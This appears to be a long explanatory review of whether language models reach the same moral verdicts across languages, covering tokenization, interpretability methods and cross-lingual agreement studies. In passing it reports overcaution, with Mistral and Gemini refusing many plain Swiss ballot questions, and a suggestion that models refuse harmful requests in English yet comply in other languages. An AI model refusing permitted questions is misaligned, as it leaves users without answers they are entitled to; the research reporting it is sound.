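# Do language models make one moral judgment in every language? Internal English, shared representations and cross-lingual agreement

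## How a language model answers one moral question in many languages

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its developers train it on writing in many languages at once, so a single network can answer in any of them. English usually makes up the largest share of that writing. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training text for Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. The Chinese text still came to 2.6 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

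People ask language models factual questions and also normative ones, which are about what is right, what is permitted or what ought to be done. A model's verdict is its final answer to a normative question, such as "wrong" or "not wrong".

Suppose a language model answers that an act is wrong in English, Chinese and Hindi. It may have judged the act once, using one computation for all three answers, or three times, using separate computations that reached the same verdict. The answers look identical either way, so nobody can tell which happened from the answers alone.

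A parent reads a teenage daughter's diary to find out whether she is in danger. Sensible people disagree about whether this was wrong, because the girl has a claim to privacy and the parent has a duty to protect her. A researcher could ask one model about the case in English, Chinese and Hindi, requesting a one-word verdict each time, either "wrong" ("错" in Chinese, "गलत" in Hindi) or the opposite.

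### From the question to a verdict

A tokenizer first splits the question into tokens. Common words often get their own token, while rarer ones are split into several. Llama 3.1, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Most developers build the vocabulary, the list of possible tokens, with byte-pair encoding. This method starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text into a new token, until the vocabulary is large enough. If English dominates the sample, long English strings get their own tokens, while text in other scripts stays split into short pieces.

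The effect is easy to measure by comparing the same sentences across languages. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o tokenizer needs 1.26 times as many tokens for Chinese as for English, and 1.59 times as many for Hindi. With Llama 3, the Hindi figure rises to 2.56. OpenAI kept the same tokenizer for GPT-5, and DeepSeek's V4 models still split plain text exactly as V3 did, with 2.81 Hindi tokens for each English one, according to Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*. English does not always need the fewest tokens, though. On the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, counted only 0.84 Chinese tokens per English token with DeepSeek's tokenizer.

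If the diary question takes 30 tokens in English with the GPT-4o tokenizer, it would take roughly 38 in Chinese and 48 in Hindi, assuming the question is like an average sentence. The model receives three sequences of different lengths that share almost no tokens except punctuation.

Next the model looks up each token in a learned table and retrieves a list of numbers, which is the token's first hidden state. (A hidden state is the list of numbers a model holds for one token at one layer.) "Diary", "日记" and "डायरी" have different rows in the table, or several rows each if the tokenizer splits them. The architecture doesn't make those rows similar, so any similarity between them comes from training.

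A stack of layers then revises the lists. Each layer adds a correction to what is already there, which Wendler and colleagues write as

h_i^(j) = h_i^(j−1) + f_j(h_1^(j−1), …, h_i^(j−1))

The token's position in the text is i, the layer is j, and f_j is the function that layer learned in training. This function consists of attention, which brings in information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. The formula stops at h_i because a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Only the state at the end of the prompt can therefore reflect the whole question, so researchers who want to detect a verdict as it forms usually look there.

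The three sizes of Llama 2 have 32, 40 and 80 layers, with between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers in each hidden state. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) studied Google's smaller Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers per state. In that model, a 30-token question produces 1,020 hidden states after the table lookup, or about 2.6 million numbers. None of these numbers is labelled as belonging to English, Hindi or no language at all.

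The last step, unembedding, turns numbers back into words. The model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix W_U that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. That yields a score z_t for each token t, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

P(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

In the English run, the model's answer depends on whether it gives "wrong" or "not" the higher probability, while in the Chinese run it depends on how the probability of "错" ("wrong") compares with those of different tokens in the same vocabulary.

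Software then picks a token from this distribution, usually with some randomness, and in close cases this randomness strongly affects the answer. Suppose "wrong" has a probability of 0.55 in English, its counterpart has the same probability in Hindi, and the rest goes to "not wrong" in each language. One random draw in each language will give matching answers only about half the time (0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505), even though the model treats the two versions identically. At 0.95, the answers will match about nine times in ten. A single pair of conflicting answers about the diary is therefore weak evidence that the two languages led to different computations. Researchers can turn the randomness down, repeat the question many times, or compare the probabilities directly.

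### Written reasoning becomes new input

Each pass through the layers produces one token. The system adds that token to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. This matters most when the model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving the verdict.

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an example from Llama 3.3 70B. Margo sees the neighbours' children riding their bikes over her flower bed, and the model has to choose what she should do, given the principle that one shouldn't shout at other people's kids. The model writes four steps. It first identifies the issue as respect for other people's property and boundaries, then covers what Margo and the children intend, then considers how the children and their parents would see things, and finally decides that Margo should call the parents.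 When the model produces its final answer, its input includes all four steps as well as the question.

The input language is the one in which the user asks the question, and the reasoning language is the one in which the model writes its chain of thought. The two can differ, as when a model answers a Hindi question about the diary with a page of English reasoning and then a Hindi verdict. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) offers a method for measuring the influence of each separately. When a model answers in one word, anything the three languages share has to be in the hidden states, but when it reasons first, what they share can also appear in the written text.

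### Tools for looking inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks. Lincroft and colleagues, whose PatchLens tool lets people try two interpretability methods in a browser without programming, divide the field's methods into observational and interventional. Observational methods read a hidden state without changing it, which shows what the model represents. To find out what the model uses, interventional methods change a state and record the effect on the output. Both require access to the model's internals, so researchers outside the companies that build the models mostly work on those with public weights, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

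The logit lens reads. It takes a hidden state from a middle layer and treats it as if it were the last one:

softmax(W_U h)

In practice, the lens applies the model's final normalisation step first, as *MicroLens* (2026) specifies, and then ranks words for every layer and position. In some models, the top-ranked words in the middle layers are English even when the prompt is not. The lens gives only a partial view, because later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, and the model may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked word.

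A probe also reads, but for a property that the researcher chooses in advance. It is a simple classifier, often of the form

P(property | h) = σ(w·h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the researcher fits the weights w and the constant b on labelled examples. To probe for condemnation, one would collect hidden states from many moral questions, label each "wrong" or "not wrong", fit the probe, and test it on the diary. A probe that succeeds proves less than it seems to. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) stresses that high accuracy does not mean the later layers use the information, since a probe can pick up a pattern that plays no part in the model's own computation.

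Probes require the researcher to know what to look for. Sparse autoencoders relax that. A single number in a hidden state often takes part in representing several unrelated things, because the network packs in more concepts than it has numbers. The autoencoder is a second, separate network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary:

a = φ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

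The function φ sets weak signals to zero, so most entries in the list a are zero, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total activity in a. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that the dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the hidden state has numbers. Ideally, each entry, or feature, responds to one recognisable thing, which a researcher can check by reading the texts that activate it most. Qian and Scherrer point out that this method cannot detect anything the reconstruction leaves out.

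Activation patching intervenes. It copies a hidden state from one run, the donor, into another:

h_i^(j) in the target run ← h_i^(j) from the donor run

Lincroft and colleagues illustrate patching with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on each prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one internal state replaced by the matching state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now continues with "Paris", that state was enough to produce the change. If it still continues with "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else. For the diary question, a researcher could write a second prompt in which the parent reads the diary out of idle curiosity, patch states from that run into the original, and see at which layers this changes the verdict to "wrong".

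The donor may also come from another language, which makes patching the most direct tool for testing whether the model makes one judgment or three. But a hidden state can carry several things at once, so a Chinese donor might carry a signal to answer in Chinese as well as any information about the diary. Qian and Scherrer therefore repeat their patches with donors from unrelated sentences and with an average over many donors. An effect that remains in those tests cannot depend on the content of the particular sentence.

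Steering is the other common intervention. It keeps the existing state and pushes it in some direction v, with a number α to set the strength:

h ← h + αv

Researchers often obtain v by subtraction, for example by taking the model's average state over acts it condemns and subtracting the average over acts it does not. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) presents steering as a way to test whether a feature helps cause a behaviour or only accompanies it, and adds that the effect varies greatly with the layer. Features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool for reading a model's internal states, can also serve as v. However, researchers may read those states well and still fail to change the model's behaviour. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that mechanistic methods failed to correct a model's errors even though its internal representations were nearly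 perfect.

### Why people ask in several languages

Unlike an arithmetic problem, the diary question has no answer that everyone would accept. Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models*, concluded that accuracy is the wrong measure for such cases and instead tested whether a model's answers stayed consistent across ten rewordings of the same question.

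Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, had already given this idea a general form. If some inputs stand in a relation P, and the right answers to them must then stand in a relation Q, a model f ought to satisfy

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

They applied it to bail decisions, among other things, and found that GPT-3.5 was sometimes more likely to grant bail to a suspect who had committed more crimes. A violation like this shows that at least one answer is wrong, even when we don't know the correct decision, but it doesn't show which one.

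Translation gives a simple way to check a model's consistency. If two questions are translations of each other, the model should give the same verdict on both. A model's cross-lingual agreement is the share of questions on which it gives the same verdict in two or more languages. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) explains that translation changes a question's form almost completely but keeps its meaning, so a model that understands the meaning should give the same answer. Agreement does not show that the answer is correct, however. In the paper's own example, a model answers "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German when the correct answer is Rabat, so it is consistent but wrong in both languages.

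Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, observe that the main ethical traditions all require an agent's commitments not to shift arbitrarily between equivalent situations. They gave three fairly small models reframed versions of the same scenario and found that up to 78% of the pairs of answers were contradictory. Some of the reframings also slightly changed the moral tension, so some of the contradictions may be legitimate variation. But a model's answers can evidently conflict even within one language, so a study comparing languages needs to measure this inconsistency as a baseline. Agreement may also be weak evidence of sound judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a model whose verdicts became more consistent while its accuracy on the morals of fables fell.

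The question also matters in practice. Most people who use these models are not English speakers, but most safety testing happens in English. A family asking in Hindi could therefore get different advice from one asking in English, without either family knowing.

Different advice would be less clearly a fault than the formula suggests. Translations are rarely exact. The natural Chinese phrase for reading someone's diary in such a story, 偷看, implies that the parent did it secretly, and a harsher verdict might only reflect that. Norms about privacy within families also differ from place to place. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) ask whether a change of language leads a model to adopt the moral reasoning of a particular community, or only changes how it expresses abstractions that all its languages share. If the model does adopt a community's reasoning, two different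 verdicts on the diary could both be reasonable for the people who asked.

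## How far models agree with themselves across languages on moral and political questions

Researchers usually report cross-lingual agreement in one of two ways. Pairwise agreement takes two languages at a time. If v_a(q) is a model's verdict on question q in language a, then

A(a, b) = the share of questions q for which v_a(q) = v_b(q)

All-language agreement is stricter and can be much lower, because a question counts only if the verdict is the same in every language. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to yes-or-no questions 90% of the time in each of four languages, and the exceptions are random. Any two languages would match on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²), but all four would match on only 66% (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴).

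Language has no effect in this example, but a researcher who saw only the 82% figure might conclude that translation changes the verdict on almost a fifth of questions. The within-language baseline has to match the measure, so a comparison of two languages needs two runs in English, and a comparison of four needs four.

Agreement across languages has a baseline as well as an upper limit, because a model that condemns nearly everything will give mostly the same answers in any language, whether or not those answers depend on the question.

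### Why the baseline matters

Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, compared actions and not moral verdicts, but their study shows clearly what goes wrong without a baseline. They gave models the same tasks in up to 41 languages and had them work step by step, choosing from five tools such as search, a calculator and a translator. (The tools were dummies. The researchers recorded each call but never ran it.) They then scored how similar two sequences of steps were, from 0 to 1. Within-language agreement, I_within, compares two runs in one language, while cross-language agreement, I_cross, compares runs in two languages. Their ratio

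I_cross / I_within

is the share of a model's own reproducibility that survives a change of language.

With moderate randomness in their output, four of the larger models had average agreement of 0.70 within a language and 0.60 across languages. When the researchers turned the randomness off, agreement within a language rose to 0.84, while agreement across languages barely changed, at 0.61. Randomness had made the effect of language look smaller than it was. It had also distorted the ranking of the models. Sarvam-M, a model specialised for Indian languages, at first seemed the least affected by language, with cross-language agreement at 92% of its within-language agreement. That ratio was high only because the model reproduced its own steps so poorly within a single language. Without randomness, the ratio was between 71% and 73% for all four models.

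A common remedy for unstable output is to run a model several times and take a majority vote. Mukherjee and colleagues tried this on two models, running each ten times in two sets of five and taking a separate vote in each set so that they could compare the votes. Voting raised agreement between languages by 0.052 and 0.053, but it raised agreement within a language more, by 0.078 and 0.071. The ratio of cross-language to within-language agreement fell slightly for both models.

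Chance similarity was also high. With only five tools to choose from, two sequences written for different tasks had an average similarity of 0.56. When Mukherjee and colleagues subtracted this baseline, the share of the models' reproducibility that remained after a change of language fell from 71–73% to 15–18%.

### Swiss ballots in four languages

Switzerland holds several federal votes a year, and the government explains each proposal in an official booklet in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, put 48 of these votes to leading models. Each model read the booklet's short summary in one of the languages and had to answer yes or no. The results vary enormously between models:

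| Model | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh | Same answer in every language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77.1% |
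| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50.0% |

GPT-5.4 contradicted itself on one of 48 votes, and Mistral on 24. Llama approved almost every proposal in Italian but only about half in French. Statistical tests confirmed differences between languages only for Mistral and Llama, and Llama's differences always involved Italian.

Qwen and Grok both have a consistency score of 83.3%, but Qwen's score is much better evidence that the content of the proposals decided its answers. Grok rejected nearly everything, so four unrelated sets of answers with its yes-rates would still agree on about 61% of votes by chance. Four sets with Qwen's yes-rates would agree on only about 12%.

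Mistral refused 42% of the Romansh questions, and Barmettler dropped refusals from the comparison, so Mistral's 82% yes-rate in Romansh is based on only about 28 answers. If every refusal counted as a no, the rate would fall to about 48%, still far above the 17% in German. Dropping refusals also inflates the consistency score, because a vote with one refusal counts as consistent with three matching answers instead of four. Refusing a question in one language but answering it in another is also a difference in treatment. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Barmettler left out of the main comparison, refused 98% of the short German questions but 54% of the Romansh ones.

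Barmettler set the randomness to zero and asked each question once, so there is no baseline from repeated runs. The nearest substitute is a test that varied how much of the booklet the models saw, in which they gave consistent answers on 81–96% of votes. Most of the consistency scores in the table are in or near that range, but Llama's and Mistral's are far below it, so language clearly mattered more than the amount of information for those two models.

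GPT-5.4's German answers matched the real outcome of the vote 97.9% of the time, which suggests that it may have memorized some of the results. Barmettler checked six models on votes held after their release and found no significant drop in how often they matched the outcome, though there were few such votes (eight each for Llama and Command A). Barmettler also argues that memorization cannot undermine the comparison between languages, because it would make a model's answers consistent across languages, and Llama's and Mistral's were not. This argument holds for the low scores, but memorization could still explain the high ones, because a model can give the same answer in four languages by recalling the result, without judging the proposal in any of them.

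### One question, 5,760 prompts

In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) chose questions with no outcome that a model could have memorized. The questions came from the European Values Study, a large survey of Europeans' beliefs that already exists in professional human translations. They matched 142 of its questions across Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish, and used the 24 that offer five answers, mostly ranging from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

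Labat and colleagues tested two hypotheses. A "polyglot" model has one answer to a question and gives it in every language. A "multitude" behaves like a group of monolingual models, each with its own values, so its answers are steady within a language but differ between languages. Disagreement between two languages isn't enough to establish the second hypothesis, because an erratic model would produce it too. They therefore asked each question in every combination of 120 answer orders, eight languages, three prompt endings and two kinds of answer label, for a total of 5,760 variants per question. They recorded the model's most probable answer each time instead of sampling one at random.

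Over thirty open models answered ten of the questions, but only seven gave their most common answer to more than 40% of the variants. Choosing among the five answers at random would give 20%. Those seven models then answered all 24 questions. The most consistent, Llama 3.1 70B, gave its most common answer 59% of the time, or 77% if "strongly agree" and "agree" count as one answer and the two levels of disagreement count as another.

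To find out how much of this instability comes from language, Labat and colleagues used mutual information, which measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(R; X) = H(R) − H(R | X)

Here R is the model's answer to a question, X is the feature of the prompt under study, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For Llama 3.1 70B, the answer has an average entropy of 1.49 bits. Knowing the language reduces this by 0.187 bits, and knowing the order of the answer options reduces it by 0.211 bits.

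In this model, shuffling the answer options therefore matters about as much as switching between Czech and Portuguese. Order also matters more than language in three of the other six models, while language matters more in the remaining three, most clearly in Qwen2.5 7B (0.353 bits against 0.260). However, the comparison somewhat favours order because there are 120 orders and only eight languages. Each order covers 48 variants and each language 720, and smaller groups differ more by chance. A standard approximation puts the resulting inflation at up to 0.06 bits for order and less than 0.01 for language, which is enough to reverse the result in the four models where order matters more. When Labat and colleagues normalised the figures to correct for the number of categories, language mattered more in all seven models (0.082 against 0.050 for Llama 3.1 70B).

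Language affects Llama's answers, but it accounts for only about an eighth of the model's uncertainty. A researcher who asked each question once per language, always with the answers in the same order, would see many disagreements that have little to do with language.

The averages also hide large differences between questions. All seven models, in all eight languages, rejected a statement favouring sex discrimination in hiring. Apart from one neutral answer on each question, they also agreed that homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples and that taxes should go towards preventing pollution. Answers differed most between languages on work and family: whether people need a job to develop their talents, whether work should come before spare time, whether children must care for sick parents, and whether having children is a duty to society. On the question about jobs and talents,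 knowing the language reduced uncertainty about the answer by 0.56 bits on average, even with the answers merged into agree, neutral and disagree. For the questions on which the languages agreed, the figure was between 0.12 and 0.15. The same model can therefore look like a polyglot on one question and a multitude on another, and Labat and colleagues conclude that neither hypothesis holds in all cases.

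When a model answers a question the same way across languages, different models also tend to agree on it. Labat and colleagues suggest that safety training may be responsible, since developers train models to avoid discriminatory or harmful statements, while few guidelines cover the duty to care for one's parents. They could not distinguish this explanation from the possibility that models link their languages better on some subjects than on others. Still, the pattern is a reason to be cautious about inferring a single internal judgment from agreement across languages. Llama and Qwen do not share hidden states, so their agreement must have another cause, perhaps similar training. That cause could also make one model's Czech and Portuguese answers agree.

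### Political questionnaires and free text

Studies of models' political opinions give conflicting impressions of how much language matters. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) reports very small differences between English and four other Western European languages. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found larger differences across only English, Spanish and French. They gave five models the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that places people on an economic axis and a social axis, four times in each language. In Spanish or French, four or five of the ten possible pairs of models reversed their left-right order from English.

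Some of those swaps involve models that were nearly tied. When the researchers repeated the exercise with independent translations, the broad pattern held, but the size and sometimes the direction of particular shifts changed with the wording or the questionnaire. Levy Yeyati and colleagues conclude that such tests measure a model's position in a given language on a given questionnaire, not a political attribute independent of both.

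In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the same questionnaire to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, and also varied the instructions, the answer format and the order of the options. Changing the language often moved a model by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to +10. They interpret these shifts as drift around a shared ideological core. Their main evidence is that models told to play a role, such as a left-wing libertarian or a right-wing authoritarian, landed in roughly the right region in every language. This shows that the models can tell the ideologies apart in all 14 languages, but it is weaker evidence about the opinions they express when they aren't assigned a role.

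Questionnaires make models choose between set answers, but most users read prose that models write. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models write about 74,000 passages in response to prompts in 16 languages, on 14 topics such as immigration and climate change. For every combination of model, language and topic, they asked for passages that were in favour, against and neutral. They trained a classifier to tell the two sides apart, and used it to locate the neutral passages between them. If a model's "neutral" passages on gender are closer to its passages arguing for one side in Greek than in English, the language has moved what they call the neutral point.

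Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in the models' answers, and the choice of model for only 12%. Almost all of the language effect depended on the topic, so no language shifted answers in the same direction on every topic. The models also shifted in similar ways, with the average pattern of ten models predicting that of the eleventh with a correlation of 0.61. However, all of them received the same translated prompts, so a slanted phrase in the Greek version, for example, could have shifted every model's answers.

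The systematic variation was also a small part of the total. Differences between prompts within a single combination of model, language and topic made up 88% of all variation, while language accounted for about 7%. Setting the randomness to zero didn't change this split, so the 88% comes from the prompts themselves. Amayuelas and colleagues describe this as sensitivity to how a request is worded, but their prompts also varied in genre and in the aspect of the topic they covered. Either way, comparing one Greek passage with one English passage reveals very little about the effect of Greek.

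### Do the answers follow the speakers?

Farid and colleagues raised the possibility that a change of language makes a model adopt the moral outlook of a community. If it does, the model's answers should move towards those of the people who speak the language, which can be tested against large surveys. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) took questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study that ask how justifiable an act is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They asked GPT-4o-mini each question ten times in every language the surveys had used, averaged its answers, and compared them with those of each country's population.

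Vicario and colleagues compared one small model's answers in different languages with population surveys. The answers varied by language and matched the surveys best for English-speaking and Western European countries. Western and non-Western countries differed less in the model's answers than in the surveys. The results again depended on the subject. The model condemned bribery, tax evasion and fare dodging in nearly every language, and more strictly than people do. On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's answers did. The model was from an older generation, so the details may not carry over to current ones.

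Other comparisons also failed to find that models' answers in a language match the views of its speakers. Amayuelas and colleagues found that the differences they measured between languages matched known cultural values no better than chance. German- and French-speaking Swiss regularly vote differently on subjects such as welfare and the army, but Barmettler found no significant link between those gaps and the gaps between models' German and French answers. That test covered only 48 votes, so it could easily have missed a modest link. So far, the evidence that language changes some answers is stronger than the evidence that it moves them toward local opinion.

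### Differences of tone and differences of verdict

A model can reach the same verdict in two languages and still give the two readers different impressions. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026), the largest study of such differences, covers 309,815 real conversations with three Claude models in 20 languages. Anthropic had Claude mark which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, each reply expressed, and then looked for values that tend to appear together. This produced four axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution (admitting uncertainty versus delivering a polished result).

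Of the four axes, Claude's replies varied most between languages on warmth versus rigour. They were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, with more humour and more praise for the user's ideas, and most rigorous in English and Russian, where they more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Anthropic controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users themselves expressed. But the users in each language were different people with different problems, rather than people asking translations of one question, and the four axes together capture only 15% of the variation in the values expressed. Anthropic also did not measure whether Claude's conclusions differed between languages.

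A Hindi reply to the diary question might begin with sympathy for a frightened parent and an English one with the daughter's right to privacy, even if both conclude that the parent was wrong. Researchers comparing verdicts would correctly count this as agreement. Those comparing expressed values would also be right to report a difference, but that difference can't show that a model makes different moral judgments in different languages. Verdicts are harder to separate from expressed values when a reader has to infer the verdict. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is.

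In a smaller test, *Do AIs think differently in different languages?* (2025), the journalist Kelsey Piper put 15 questions based on the World Values Survey to ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, in six languages and three times per language. The models gave nearly uniform answers when asked whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement. They strongly disagreed, for instance, that a son's education matters more than a daughter's. Their answers to open questions varied more. When asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT put good manners first in Chinese and tolerance first in English. DeepSeek, however, consistently chose tolerance in Chinese, and Piper warns against using culture to explain what may be random variation.

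One of Piper's examples comes closer to a change of verdict. A user wants to attend a protest against new labour laws, and the user's sister thinks it is dangerous. DeepSeek explained how to reassure her in both English and Chinese, but in Chinese it also reliably tried to talk the user out of going. ChatGPT did not do this in Chinese, so the language alone can't explain the difference.

Piper also noticed, in a chat window, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned in English before translating its answer, and suggested that this could explain why the answers were so uniform. Similarly, the agents that Mukherjee and colleagues studied wrote their reasoning almost entirely in Latin characters, even when the task was in Tamil or Odia, and used the translator more than any other tool on five of the six sets of tasks. When the researchers removed the translator, the agents' steps became less alike across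 languages on most sets of tasks for three of the four models, after a correction for length. The language of the written reasoning may also matter more than the language of the question when models make moral judgments. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* compared English and Chinese and found that changing the reasoning language shifted judgments about twice as much as changing the input language. A model can therefore give the same judgment in two languages because it wrote out much the same English argument for both.

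## Four explanations for the same verdict in two languages

Suppose a model is asked in English, Chinese and Hindi whether the parent was wrong to read the diary, and it says yes in all three reliably enough to rule out chance. At least four processes could produce that result. They differ in how much of the computation the model shares across languages rather than repeating for each one.

Explanation A is the English pivot. The model converts the Chinese question into English-like hidden states, reaches a verdict there and converts the verdict back into Chinese. The pivot can be another language. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) reports that some models trained mainly on Japanese default to Japanese instead. Under A, these conversions can lose meaning. If 偷看 ("read secretly") in the Chinese version becomes an English-like state that means only "read", the verdict won't take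 into account that the parent did it secretly.

Under explanation B, the model judges in language-neutral representations, like a bilingual judge who reads each case in the original. English has no special role, so a distinction that only Chinese marks could still affect the verdict. The model must still track which language to answer in. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) describes activation-patching experiments in which researchers changed the language and the concept independently, which suggests that models can store the two separately.

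In Explanation C, both languages share one representation of the situation (a parent, a teenage daughter, a private diary, a fear for her safety), but the model weighs privacy against protection separately in each. The verdicts match if both weighings happen to favour privacy.

Under explanation D, the model reaches its verdict separately in each language, and the verdicts agree because it learned similar judgments in both. English and Hindi writing may both contain plenty of advice that takes the teenager's side, or the developers may have rewarded similar answers in both languages during preference training, the later stage in which they train a model towards answers that people prefer.

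A formula from *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* helps to separate the four. Li, Kang and De Bie fitted it to models' verdicts on everyday moral conflicts:

log(P(wrong) / (1 − P(wrong))) = β₀ + Σ_d β_d s_d

Here s_d is how strongly a consideration d, such as care or loyalty, features in the story. The weight β_d is how far that consideration moves the verdict, and β₀ is the model's general severity. Language models scored the stories, so the formula describes behaviour, not hidden states. If the model did a similar calculation internally, A and B would have one set of scores and one set of weights for all languages. C would have one set of scores but separate weights for each language. D would have separate scores and weights for each language, which would be similar only because the training was similar.

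### How the explanations fit real models

The closest real example of C concerns refusals. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indian languages. They found the direction in its hidden states that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, separately for English and five Indian languages. In a middle layer, the English direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the Indian ones, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

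The later steps were much less alike. Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of its 128 small subnetworks, called experts. Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use best tracked harm in each language. English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language in that middle layer, but at most two in the last layer. They suggest this may be one reason a model refuses a request in English but complies with it in another language.

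The match with C isn't exact. "Harmful" is already partly a verdict, so the shared stage may include some of the judging. Sarvam-30B also wrote its reasoning mostly in English, even when answering in an Indian language, which looks more like A. One model can evidently fit different explanations at different stages.

The evidence on D comes from training text. Farid and colleagues took phrases from the moral reasoning of OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, and searched for them in that data. About 97% of the web documents they found for English answers were in English, and 89% of those for Chinese answers were in Chinese. They conclude that similar moral reasoning can emerge from different texts in different languages. I would not put much weight on this as support for D, because the search looks for exact wording, and a Chinese phrase will mostly lead to Chinese documents wherever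 the model learned the judgment.

*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) offers evidence against a fully shared process, at least for factual questions. In every language tested, GPT and Gemini models answered questions more accurately in the original language than in English translation. If the models converted everything to English or to a neutral form, translating the questions first should have had little effect on accuracy. But a translation can also garble a name or a detail, which would lower the English scores under any of the four explanations.

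### What one judgment requires

Matching answers are only the first of three conditions that "one judgment" should have to meet:

1. The verdict is the same in both languages.
2. The same considerations lead to it.
3. When the verdict changes in one language, it changes in the other.

The second condition matters because verdicts can match for unrelated reasons. A Hindi verdict of "not wrong" might rest on family loyalty, and an English one on the daughter's safety. Farid and colleagues looked for such differences by testing which kinds of moral wording predicted that a model would permit an act, using 264,897 decisions on translated moral questions. In English, Chinese and Russian, words about care and fairness predicted permission, while words about loyalty, authority and sanctity predicted the opposite. In Hindi, words about loyalty strongly predicted permission. However, the researchers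 had translated their word lists from English, so some of the difference may come from the lists.

Models can also meet the second condition and fail the first. Li, Kang and De Bie found that the ranking of the weights β_d stayed similar between English and Chinese (an average rank correlation of 0.88), even though many verdicts changed. Switching languages mostly made the verdicts harsher or more lenient overall. Farid and colleagues also found English and Chinese to be similar.

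To test the third condition, researchers have to change the model and keep the case the same. Changing the case so that the parent reads the diary out of idle curiosity may make the verdict harsher in both languages, but two judges with the same textbook would also both react to the new fact. Researchers instead have to change how the model judges using only one language, then ask about the same case in the other. The change has to affect the judgment and not just its wording, because blocking the word "错" ("wrong") would remove the Chinese verdict and leave the English one intact under all four explanations.

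### Agreement without dependence

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on facts in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*. They taught the model Qwen2.5-7B facts about 200 invented authors in English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They then used English questions to train it to claim to know nothing about two of the authors. Before this "unlearning", its answers about those two scored 95 out of 100 in English and 100 in Chinese. Afterwards, the English score fell by 88 points and the Chinese score by only 8.

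The model's answers in the two languages had agreed almost perfectly, so it met the first condition, but it clearly failed the third. Unlearning in Chinese showed the same pattern, lowering the Chinese score by 90 points and the English score by 11. English was more closely tied to some other languages, and unlearning in English also cut the German score by 45 points and the Turkish score by 49. Dependence between languages therefore varies in degree, and a model could fit B for English and German but D for English and Chinese.

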